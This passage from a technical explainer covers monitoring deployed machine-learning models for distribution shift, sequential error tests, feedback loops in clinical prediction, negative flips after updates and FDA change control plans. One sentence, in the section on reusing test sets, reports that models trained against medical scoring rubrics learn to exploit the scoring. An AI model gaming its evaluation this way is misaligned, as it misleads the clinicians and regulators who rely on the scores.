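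W = ∫ |F_train(v) − F_live(v)| dv

For two samples of equal size, the distance is the average gap between corresponding values when both samples are sorted. If four training images have brightness 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and four live images have 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.15.

Chance alone might produce a distance of 0.15, so the monitor also computes a p-value by bootstrapping. It draws many random samples from the training data and measures how far each lies from the full training set. If 4 of 1,000 samples lie at least as far away as the live data, the p-value is 0.004. The monitor then compares the live data's distance with thresholds the user chose. If the distance is below the lowest threshold, the system accepts the model's outputs and stores the distance for later reports. The system can ask a person or switch to a fallback if the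 distance is above that threshold.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) connects SafeML to a model of a vehicle platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a human-driven one. A neural network reads speed-limit signs. SafeML compares the red, green and blue pixel values of each image with those of training images of the sign the network reported. A Bayesian network (a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities) combines this result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of its sensors. It outputs a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

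When speed and distance were in order and SafeML raised no flag, the simulated system gave 42% for "fully safe" and 4% for "critical ML failure". When SafeML raised a flag, these changed to 2% and 54%, and the vehicle fell back to a basic form of adaptive cruise control. This is a sensible way to let doubt about one component affect a decision about the whole vehicle, which an alarm alone does not do.

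The evidence that it works is thin, because the paper lists only ten cases with SafeML in place. SafeML flagged eight of them, including two signs that the network had read correctly. The team also concentrated on misread images, so the results don't show how often SafeML would interrupt normal driving. According to the paper's equation, a p-value of 0.01 or less in any one channel triggers a flag, so chance alone would flag between 1% and 3% of ordinary images. However, a sentence beside the equation requires all three channels to deviate. The 54% follows from the probabilities that the designers put into the Bayesian network and is not a measured failure rate. It is the same for every flagged image as long as the vehicle keeps to the limit.

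### What the inputs cannot show

Many shifts in input data do no harm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag, or moved to one side. Only moving the digits consistently made the network less accurate, although this change looks the mildest to a human reader. They also tested another model on photographs with three levels of fog, and only the densest fog consistently made it less accurate. An input monitor sensitive enough to catch the harmful changes could easily have raised alarms about the harmless ones too.

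The opposite mistake, missing a real failure, is more dangerous. An input monitor uses only x, so its alarm rate depends only on P(x). A concept shift can leave P(x) unchanged, and the alarm rate then stays the same however bad the model has become. In the scooter example, riders look the same after the rule changes, so no statistic computed from the camera images can show that the detector's labels are now wrong.

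Some methods try to avoid both mistakes by estimating the model's errors without labels. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) tracks how often the estimated error exceeds a threshold and ignores input changes that don't affect that frequency. But Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* that methods without labels need assumptions about how well calibrated the deployed model is, and that these are difficult to validate. A concept shift can make such assumptions fail.

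### Counting failures by situation

Engineers can learn more from the labels they have when they also have information about circumstances, as with the separate miss rates for day and night. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, extend this idea to the whole operational domain. They divide the domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain, low wind and night, and assume that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation.

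For every situation, CUBICS keeps a count of successes r and failures s and converts them into a belief b that the component works, an uncertainty u, and an expected success rate E:

b = r / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W), E = b + a·u

W is the weight of the starting assumption, here 2, and a is the success rate assumed before any evidence, here one half. With no evidence, u is 1 and E equals a. As cases accumulate, u shrinks towards zero.

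Herd and colleagues tested the method on YOLOv12, a widely used object detector, with labelled images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes. The table counts each labelled person in an image as one case.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Expected share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
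| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The failure in fog doesn't show in the pooled figure. Herd and colleagues regard fog at dawn or dusk as a situation with too little evidence, where the maker should test more or restrict the vehicle. The 22 cases already justify a restriction. If they are independent, the true share of people found is roughly between 8% and 45%, well below the pooled 65%. But several of the people may have appeared in the same image, which would widen the range.

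When it is unclear which situation a vehicle is in, CUBICS divides each failure among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If it gives rain an 80% probability and dry weather 20%, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 to the failures for rain and 0.2 to those for dry weather. CUBICS then calculates an overall failure rate by weighting each situation by how often it occurs. For detecting people, this produced the same expected rate as pooling all situations, but with 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the uncertainty about rare situations and about how common they are. In a separate simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true rates over 5,000 cycles.

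CUBICS never discounts old evidence, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge and which is a serious weakness in a monitor of change. If the detector's success rate on clear days suddenly fell from 65% to 50%, the estimate would still be 62% after another 1,000 cases. The number of situations also grows quickly, since ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations, most of them with hardly any data. The method cannot account for a situation that nobody defined. It also requires a check of whether each detection was right, for which this study used the labels in the data set.

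### Testing against the correct answers

Once some correct answers are available, a team can compare the live error rate with the one it measured before release. Running an ordinary statistical test every week makes a false alarm likely over time. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and uses fresh data, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a sequential test, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the team looks. Let U be an upper bound on the error rate before release, and let ε be the increase that the team is willing to tolerate. After t live cases, the test computes a lower bound L_t on the live error rate and raises an alarm if

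L_t > U + ε

The lower bounds L_t in this test must be valid for every t at once, whereas an ordinary lower bound is valid only for one sample size chosen in advance. If there is at most a 5% chance that U is too low and at most a 5% chance that any L_t is too high, the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor is at most 10%.

Betting is one way to construct such a bound. Suppose a model got 100 of 1,000 test cases wrong, or 10%. In one of the paper's simulations with 1,000 cases, the margin for chance was about 2.5 percentage points. Adding that margin and a tolerance of 5 points to the 10% gives a limit of 17.5%. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 0.25/0.175, or 1.43, after every live error and by 0.75/0.825, or 0.91, after every correct answer. It raises an alarm if the stake reaches 20. As long as the true error rate is no higher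 than 17.5%, the stake does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

If the live error rate has risen to 25%, a typical run has 25 errors in the first 100 cases, which brings the stake to 5.9. After 200 cases and 50 errors, the stake is 34, so the alarm comes after roughly 170 cases. These factors suit a rise to 25%. If the rate has risen only to 20%, the stake tends to shrink and the monitor may never raise an alarm. Better versions therefore adjust the size of the bet as the data arrive.

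When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the average error rate over all live cases so far. If the model has worked well for a long time, this test is slow to detect a rise in errors. For example, if the error rate stays at 10% for 1,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 25%, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 17.5%. A team can react faster by starting a new test at every case and responding to the first alarm from any of them. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, but if each test has a chance δ of raising one, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ cases.

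Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of human labels the test needs by having a second model label most of the data. Suppose the second model labels 1,500 images, and the deployed model disagrees with 12% of those labels. People then label another 100 images and find 15 errors by the deployed model, where the second model's labels would have implied 11. The estimated error rate is 12% plus the difference of 4 points, or 16%. An inaccurate second model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the human labels correct its mistakes on average, a correction that methods with no labels lack.

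### How quickly monitors react

In their main image test, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to photographs, with one human label and 15 unlabelled images at every step. The model's average error passed the tolerated limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the test with human labels alone at about step 800, while a method without labels raised none during the experiment. In a second test, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its error passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for human labels alone. The combined method thus cut the delay by about 20% in the first test and 12% in the second. Both experiments allowed a generous 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would have made every method slower.

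A monitor that separates normal from abnormal cases well can still raise the alarm late. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) compares detectors on software agents that learned by trial and error. When the agents' observations started arriving late, the detector with the best AUROC, 0.697, took an average of 323 steps to raise an alarm. Another took 73, but its AUROC was 0.533, barely better than guessing. The slow detector's threshold was the highest score it had given in normal validation runs. Many abnormal scores were higher than normal scores at the same point in a run but stayed below that threshold until late in the run. A buyer should ask for the delay at a stated false-alarm rate, because a high AUROC does not guarantee a short delay.

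*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tests a monitor that keeps learning while in use. It uses the internal activity of models that turn camera images and instructions into a robot's movements to predict whether a task will fail. An alarm counted as early if it came before the shortest time in which the robot had completed the task. On one set of simulated tasks, the learning monitor gave early alarms in 48% of failing attempts, compared with 39% for a fixed monitor, and had fewer early false alarms (7.3% against 9.0%).

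The same work shows that an adaptive monitor can miss most failures if it updates its threshold after every attempt. Updating this way reduced false alarms to 0.5%, but the monitor caught only 29% of failures, most likely because updating on failures taught it to treat them as normal. When it updated only after successes, it caught 94% of failures, with a false alarm rate of 8.2%. Even then, it raised false alarms on 19% to 37% of successful attempts when several changes occurred together, which is when an operator most needs a reliable monitor.

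### When the response hides the event

A prediction is harder to check than a detection, because people may prevent the predicted event. A labeller can check afterwards whether a pedestrian was in the road, even if the car braked. In the hospital example with 100 flagged patients, early treatment cut the share of warnings that appeared correct from 50% to 20%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a model whose real performance never changed. When the model's alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured share of correct alerts was off by about 65% of its true value, and the measured share of cases caught was off by about 40%.

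Stable accuracy can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy only to the cancer patients a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to it, so these patients die sooner than before. The survival gap between patients with fast-growing and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model's ranking of patients remains good or even improves. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that a model which is well calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed treatment in any way that affected outcomes.

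One remedy is to calculate what would have happened without the alerts. Let D be the bad outcome, A an alert, and CE the change in the overall rate of D that the model has caused. Ansari and colleagues derive the true share of correct alerts as

P(D | A) − CE / P(A)

If the 100 flagged patients were among 1,000, P(A) is 0.1. Preventing 30 cases in 1,000 gives a CE of −0.03. The corrected figure is 0.2 + 0.03/0.1, or 50%, which is right. But the hospital has to estimate CE from how well the treatment works. If it thought the treatment had prevented only 20 cases, it would get 40%. Patients who receive a treatment usually differ from those who don't, and if the records omit an important difference, the estimate of CE will be wrong and nothing will reveal the error.

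Randomisation avoids that problem. A hospital can hide the alerts for some patients, chosen at random, and see what happens to them under ordinary care. Ansari and colleagues object that this may put patients at risk once staff have come to rely on the alerts. In the example, the hospital would have to hide about 96 alerts to measure the share of correct alerts to within 10 percentage points. If early treatment prevents 30 intensive-care cases per 100 flagged patients, about 29 patients would need intensive care that they could have avoided. That harm would be hard to justify as part of a routine check of a treatment known to work.

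A hospital can also pause the intervention for everyone, but Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that it would then have to furlough or reassign the staff who deliver it. They prefer to get more information from randomised trials of the intervention that take place anyway. The control group in such a trial gives an unbiased measure of the model's performance. Their method also uses the treated group, reweighting its patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without the intervention. In their experiments, this method picked the better of two models more reliably than using the control group alone.

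Randomising who receives an intervention speeds up detection only in some cases. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six monitoring procedures for a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a high risk by booking a follow-up appointment. A monitor that ignored the effect of these appointments was sometimes the fastest to detect a change and sometimes among the slowest. Randomising the appointments sped up detection only if the change affected patients who got one, because few patients got one in ordinary practice. The most powerful approach looked for groups of similar patients for whom the predictions were too confident, and it worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised ones. It still requires records of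 everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome. Ansari and colleagues add that such tests detect a change without measuring its size.

To find out whether patients are better off, a hospital needs a different trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to randomly chosen caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. This would have exposed the harm in the radiotherapy example, which no measure of accuracy could. But such a trial is expensive and covers only one period. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a smaller test of whether predictions influence outcomes at all. Teams can repeat it at intervals to learn whether they still need these corrections.

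### After an alarm

The response to an alarm has to match the time available. If the alarm concerns the next few seconds, the system must act by itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Simplex architecture, an established design with two controllers. A learned controller normally runs the system, but if a monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have formally verified. This is attractive because the safety argument depends mainly on the simple controller and the switch, which engineers can analyse, though the monitor must still raise its alarm in time.

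For the example vehicle, the fallback could be to slow to 20 km/h and rely on the laser-triggered brake. At that speed the car needs about 6 metres to stop on a wet road instead of 26, so it can stop in time for a person it detects much later. However, a car that suddenly slows may be hit from behind, so a monitor with frequent false alarms could make the vehicle more dangerous than it would be without one.

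Slower alarms give the operator time to decide what to do. The operator can narrow the operational domain, as Waymo did when it kept its cars off fast roads that might flood. If more night driving has pushed the detector's miss rate over its limit, the operator could cap the share of trips after dark. This works only if the team knows which conditions cause the problem, which is a strong reason to record results separately for each situation.

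If nobody can identify the conditions, the model has to be withdrawn, at least temporarily. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that hospital laboratories set two thresholds in advance, one that triggers an investigation and one that stops the tool. It treats retraining as an option after the team has found the root cause. That order is right because retraining can fit the model to a fault in the data. If a ward has started entering blood pressures late, for example, the hospital should fix the delay rather than retrain the model. Withdrawal can also do harm, because a model whose accuracy appears to have fallen may be preventing the events it predicts.

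### False alarms and the cost of labels

People stop responding to a system that is usually wrong. In one outside test, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to *From Algorithm to Bedside*. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends that hospitals estimate the burden of alerts in advance through silent deployment, in which the model runs on live patient data but staff do not see its outputs. Silent deployment also provides data on outcomes that the alerts have not influenced.

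Monitors can cause the same fatigue in the people who maintain the models. If a hospital tests 50 models every week with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, it will get about 130 false alarms a year. If five models deteriorate that year and the tests catch all of them, fewer than 4% of the alarms will be genuine. If the hospital instead uses sequential tests that each have a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, it should expect two or three false alarms over the whole life of all 50 models, but each genuine alarm will come later.

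Reducing false alarms does not lower the cost of labels, which is highest for rare failures. If the pedestrian detector misses one encounter in 10,000 and a person needs three minutes to review each, the operator pays for 500 hours of work per miss found. The emergency brake is a cheaper source of labels, because the vehicle can record a miss without human review whenever the brake fires for a pedestrian the camera did not report. If the detector's miss rate were at its limit, the fleet would record about five such events every three months, and would record ten or more only 3% of the time. However, when heavy rain blinds both the camera and the brake's sensor, the vehicle cannot record the miss this way.

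A vehicle operator that owns both the fleet and the software pays for its own labels and benefits from them. In medicine, the software's maker and the hospital using it are often separate organisations. The maker may have a legal duty to collect field evidence, but the hospital has the patients, and its doctors have to supply the correct diagnoses that serve as labels. In *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies ask for at least a yearly review of whether a model's performance needs assessing, which is less than a yearly assessment. They see significant advantages in continuous monitoring through shared registries, which would also give developers pooled data for improving their products. They consider robust continuous monitoring necessary before any tool works autonomously. A registry lets many hospitals benefit from each label,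 but a radiologist still has to read the image. Unless the purchase contract covers the radiologist's time, the hospital pays for labels that benefit the maker and every other customer, so it has a financial reason to label as little as possible.

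## What must be assessed again when the model is updated?

Retraining on recent data can repair a model whose accuracy has fallen, but it produces a new model that nobody has assessed. A team that repeats the entire assessment for every update will update rarely and leave known faults in use, while one that repeats too little may release new faults, such as the one behind Waymo's school-bus recall. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a new approval but does not specify how much work this involves.

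Makers can seldom justify using the old version's driving record as evidence that a retrained network is safe, but they have other ways to limit the reassessment. These assume that the maker controls the update, which may not be true if an outside supplier provides the model.

### How a small change spreads

A neural network uses the same internal numbers to compute every output, so unlike hand-written code, it has no separate rule for wheelchair users or for rain. When the training algorithm adjusts those numbers to reduce errors on 5,000 new images of winter evenings, the outputs for summer afternoons change too. Most of the changes are too small to alter an answer, but some turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

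A negative flip is a case the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test cases. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks with the same design and training photographs, which differed only in the random numbers from which training started. Both classified 78.3% of the test photographs correctly, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences are split equally between negative and positive flips, replacing one network with the other adds errors on 5.2% of the photographs and removes errors on another 5.2%. Accuracy stays the same, but about a quarter of the new network's errors are ones the old network did not make. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines this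 share as the "negative flip impact".

A much better model can still introduce new errors. When Yan and colleagues replaced AlexNet, an early image network, with a far more accurate successor, 3% of the photographs were negative flips, meaning that the old model classified them correctly and the new one did not. Negative flips can also occur when a model is retrained on more data, and *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) measures them in that setting. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that an update can also lose robustness on particular cases, so that a small, deliberate change to the input causes an error it did not cause before.

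An average can hide a dangerous set of flips. The invented results below compare the old and new pedestrian detectors on the same million recorded and simulated encounters.

| | Encounters | Missed by old detector | No longer missed | Newly missed | Missed by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 10,000 | 10 | 4 | 34 | 40 |
| Other pedestrians | 990,000 | 90 | 65 | 15 | 40 |
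| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 69 | 49 | 80 |

The overall miss rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 0.8 in 10,000, so the new detector meets its requirement by a wider margin than the old one. But it misses one wheelchair user in 250, up from one in 1,000.

Comparing two versions takes much less labelling than measuring either one alone. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between them, so reviewers need to check only the 118 encounters on which the detectors disagree. They will quickly notice how many of the newly missed people use wheelchairs. The full test is still needed because the comparison cannot reveal people whom both versions miss.

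Developers can also train the new model to produce fewer negative flips. Yan and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = λ Σ [α + β·cᵢ] · D(new output, old output)

D measures how far apart the two models' outputs are on training example i, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model got that example right and 0 otherwise. The constants λ, α and β set the strength of the penalty. Training with this penalty makes the new model's outputs more like the old one's, especially on examples the old one got right. In a test with a smaller network, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging the outputs of many networks in both the old and new versions reduced the flip rate to 1.7% and the error rate to 26%, but each version then had about 16 times as many parameters, which Yan and colleagues consider impractical for large-scale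 use.

The penalty reduces the problem but leaves enough flips that the team still has to look for them. The method is also less suitable after a concept shift because some of the old model's answers are no longer worth preserving.

Even the random starting point of training affects the resulting model, so a good test result for one retrained model is limited evidence about the next. For a system that its maker retrains, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) therefore treats expected accuracy as a property of the whole training recipe. A team could train ten detectors with the same recipe and compare how often each one misses wheelchair users. If the rates vary widely, the team should retest detection of wheelchair users after every retraining.

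### Tracing an update to the claims it affects

In change impact analysis, the team starts from the changed item and follows recorded dependencies to every requirement, test result and safety claim that relies on it. The team then renews the evidence for those claims and keeps the rest of the evidence. This works only if the safety case records which evidence supports which claim. The analysis might give these results for the example vehicle.

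| Update | Evidence to renew | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian | Misses, false alarms, unnecessary braking | Stopping distance, tests of the brakes |
| Retrained detector | Misses and false alarms in every situation, thresholds of the runtime monitor, share of misses that the emergency brake catches | Stopping distance, tests of the brakes |
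| New camera | Suitability of the old training and test images, all results for the detector and its monitor | Stopping distance, tests of the brakes |
| Service extended to streets around schools | List of hazards, number of encounters, coverage of the test data | Detector results for situations that the new streets share with the old |

The emergency brake must be assessed again when the detector changes, even though the update does not touch it, because its catch rate of 99 in 100 applies to the people whom the old detector missed. Suppose the brake catches 94.5% of missed wheelchair users, who sit lower, and 99.5% of other missed pedestrians. With the old detector's mix of misses, that gives 99% overall and the expected 0.2 collisions a year. The new detector misses fewer people, but with its mix of misses the brake catches only 97%. Expected collisions rise to 0.48 a year, nearly twice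 the fleet's criterion of 0.25, so the vehicle is no longer acceptable.

Regulators also sort updates by their consequences, as *Update Opacity* (2026) does for the European Union's AI Act. A change to the intended purpose, such as moving from decision support to automated decisions, requires a new assessment. An unplanned model update may require one if it materially changes accuracy or robustness. The maker of a retrained network can discover such a change only by testing, so a description such as "retrained on 2% more data" is a poor basis for deciding that an update is minor.

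Software can enforce some of these checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for running machine learning in practice. Some describe release systems that automatically block a model if it misses a safety threshold or lacks a record of its training data. Many of the studies propose designs or prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic use. Such a system would also have passed the new detector in the example unless someone had set a separate threshold for wheelchair users.

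### Reusing a mathematical proof

For some networks, engineers can prove that every input in a defined set leads to a safe output. If f is the network, D_in the set of inputs and D_out the set of safe outputs, the property is

for every x in D_in, f(x) is in D_out

Such a proof covers inputs that nobody has tested, but it can take a long time to compute and applies only to one exact set of internal numbers. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) examines how much of the proof engineers can reuse after they adjust the network slightly, or after a runtime monitor finds inputs outside D_in that the proof must now include.

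A network computes its output in layers. For each layer i, the old proof stores a set Sᵢ that contains every value the layer can produce from the permitted inputs. The set for the last layer lies inside D_out. If only the permitted inputs have changed, engineers check whether the first two layers still map every input, old or new, into S₂. If they do, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged.

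One of the paper's examples has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and the old proof limits a value in the second layer to at most 12. If the inputs can now reach 1.1, the same rough calculation gives a limit of 12.4, which seems to break the proof. An exact calculation for those two layers gives a maximum of 6.2, so the proof still holds. Rough methods overestimate the range of each layer, so an old proof can remain valid after a small change.

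Another condition uses the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. If the constant is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, each new output differs from an old output by at most 2. If the old outputs lay between 1 and 8, the new ones lie between −1 and 10, which is within a safe range of −10 to 10.

If the network itself has changed, engineers check that each layer's new version still maps every value in the previous layer's stored set into its own stored set. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks can run on many computers at once. If a layer fails its check, engineers calculate a larger set for it and work forward through the network until the results fit inside a later layer's stored set. If they never fit, the whole network may need a new proof.

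Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track using a camera. For enlarged sets of inputs, the new check took 0.2% to 5% of the original time. For adjusted networks, it took 4% to 9% in three cases and 38% in the fourth, where the original proof had been quick. The figures for adjusted networks include only the time of the slowest parallel check, so the saving in total computation was smaller.

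These savings apply to a narrow type of update. The proofs covered only the last part of the network, after the layers that process the image, largely because the available tools could not handle more. Cheng and Yan also kept the image-processing layers fixed during retraining. A detector retrained from scratch may have very different numbers in every layer, so the old sets would be unlikely to fit. Engineers also need a precise property to prove, such as a safe range for a steering output, rather than a general goal like "detect pedestrians".

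Researchers have tried other ways of reusing proofs when a model is updated. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes methods that analyse the difference between two closely related networks, and predicts that sharing proofs will become more useful as engineers become able to verify larger networks. For now, proof reuse suits a small learned controller better than a pedestrian detector, for which assessing an update still depends on statistical tests.

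### Many small losses

No finite test can show that two models are exactly equally good, so approval often relies on a non-inferiority test, which the new version passes if the evidence shows it is worse by no more than a set margin. If each version is compared only with the one before it, the losses can add up. With a margin of 2 percentage points, five updates could take a model from 95% accuracy to 85%, even though each one passed. Statisticians call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, where each new drug can be slightly worse than the last.

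Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated repeated updates to a diagnostic model in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The model started with a sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and a specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) of about 79%. An update could be up to 5 points worse on either measure if it was better on the other. The simulated maker kept proposing models that were 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When each proposal was compared only with the latest approved version, about nine updates passed, and both measures fell to about 72%.

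Comparing every proposal with the original model avoided most of this decline, and both measures ended at about 78%. But using the original as the only reference worked less well when the proposed models first improved and then fluctuated. The original scored 70%, and other policies reached and kept about 80%, but this one finished at 75% because, once a model has improved a great deal, a much worse one can still beat the original.

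Feng and colleagues therefore compare each proposal with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and reject it at the first failure. They also limit the total chance of a wrong approval, which would otherwise grow with every test. The corrected policy divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests in a moving time window. A variant restores some of the allowance when a version proves clearly better than the previous benchmark. In the first simulation, both policies approved about one update on average and kept the two measures near 78%.

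The main drawback is delay. In another simulation, the maker retrained the model as data accumulated, so most updates were real improvements. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity. Averaged over the whole period, sensitivity was 92% if the regulator approved everything without a test, 84% if each update had to match the last, and 82.5% under the corrected policies. Most of the loss came from waiting for any statistical evidence, and the extra protection against bio-creep lowered the average by another 1.5 points. That seems reasonable where a bad update could injure someone.

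The guarantees also assume a stable population, which is a harder problem. When the better version kept changing in the simulation, the corrected policy averaged 69%, slightly worse than the 71% from never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier methods control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. Makers often retrain because the distribution has shifted, so the guarantee is weakest in one of the situations where they most need to update.

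Feng and colleagues also concede that an automatic policy cannot control errors indefinitely without blocking many good updates. They suggest approving updates automatically between full reviews by human experts every couple of years. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an AI analyst judges one study after another while its decision procedure keeps changing, and can hand a doubtful study to a human expert. Its method controls errors in the analyst's decisions rather than in the approval of updates.

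### Using the same test set again

Reusing the same test data to approve each update also makes the results less reliable. Suppose a team develops 20 candidate models, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and tests them all on the same 1,000 cases. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, purely by chance. The team releases that model as an improvement of nearly two points, but its accuracy on new cases is still 90%. The effect is smaller for real candidates, because they share many errors. It is larger if developers study the failures on the test set and adjust the next candidate to fix them, because the test data then work like training data.

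The same thing can happen when a language model judges a medical system's answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) cites early evidence that models trained against medical scoring rubrics learn to exploit the scoring. The paper proposes that the maker document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a language model judge has selected.

The cleanest remedy is to collect new test data for every update. Feng and colleagues' policies do this by testing each proposed update only on data that arrive after the maker has proposed it. This requires more labels and a longer wait. Other methods come from research on machine-learning competitions, where many entrants' models are scored on the same hidden data. These methods limit how much an entrant can learn from each score, so the same data can be reused for longer. Feng and colleagues point out that these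 methods cannot evaluate an update that needs a measurement missing from the old data, such as a new blood test.

### The predetermined change control plan

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that American regulators assess a medical device at one point in time and expect it to change little afterwards. A significant change has generally required a new submission to the FDA. In 2019 the agency proposed an alternative for software that learns, and Congress made it law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

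FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) is non-binding guidance, which the agency reissued in August 2025. It divides the plan into three parts.

The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. For each change, the maker states whether software or people will make it, whether it will apply to every device or vary between hospitals, and how often to expect it. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same type, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group of patients.

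The modification protocol sets out how the maker will handle data, retrain the model, test its performance against set pass marks, and release each change. Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a law firm's summary of the reissued guidance, mentions two useful protections. The tests should confirm that performance the maker did not intend to change has not got worse, and the maker should define in advance when it will return to the previous version. Testing unchanged functions is the plan's main defence against negative flips, but it works only for the groups and measures that the protocol names.

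The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and describes how the protocol controls the risks. Two changes that are harmless separately may interact, as the detector and the emergency brake do in the example vehicle.

A plan cannot change what the device is for. According to Ballard Spahr, the maker of patient-monitoring software could use a plan to retrain the model so that it raises fewer false alarms, but not to add a new claim about what it predicts. A tool that assesses skin lesions could accept photographs from other smartphones with good enough cameras, but it could not add thermal images or become a product for patients. If an update does not meet its acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the update. Releasing it anyway would generally put the device in breach of federal law, and the FDA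 could seize the device or ask a court to stop its sale. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### One update under a plan

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, describe the second version in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The update added a second neural network, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity as well as the CT scan. The software combines this network's result with the first version's. If the patient's age, sex or lung capacity is missing, it uses the first version alone.

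The team tested both versions on the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%, though both gains could be due to chance. The second version easily met the plan's requirement that it be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first on either measure.

The published counts also imply that the two versions disagreed about ten patients. The second version was right about eight and wrong about two, so the negative flip rate was 0.7%. This is reassuringly low, probably because the second version still contains the first. A complete replacement could have produced similar averages with many more flips.

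The margin was generous, however, because a loss of 10 percentage points would have meant missing about eight of the 34 patients whom the first version identified. The team based the margin on the lower end of the uncertainty range for the first version's sensitivity (31% to 52%). A smaller original study would have had a wider range, so this method gives makers a wider margin when they have less evidence. On a rough calculation, an update that lost four of the 34 patients and gained none would still have passed the margin test, but it would have failed the plan's other requirement, that sensitivity be demonstrably above 30%. A fixed minimum like this also keeps bio-creep from lowering sensitivity past that level, however many updates follow.

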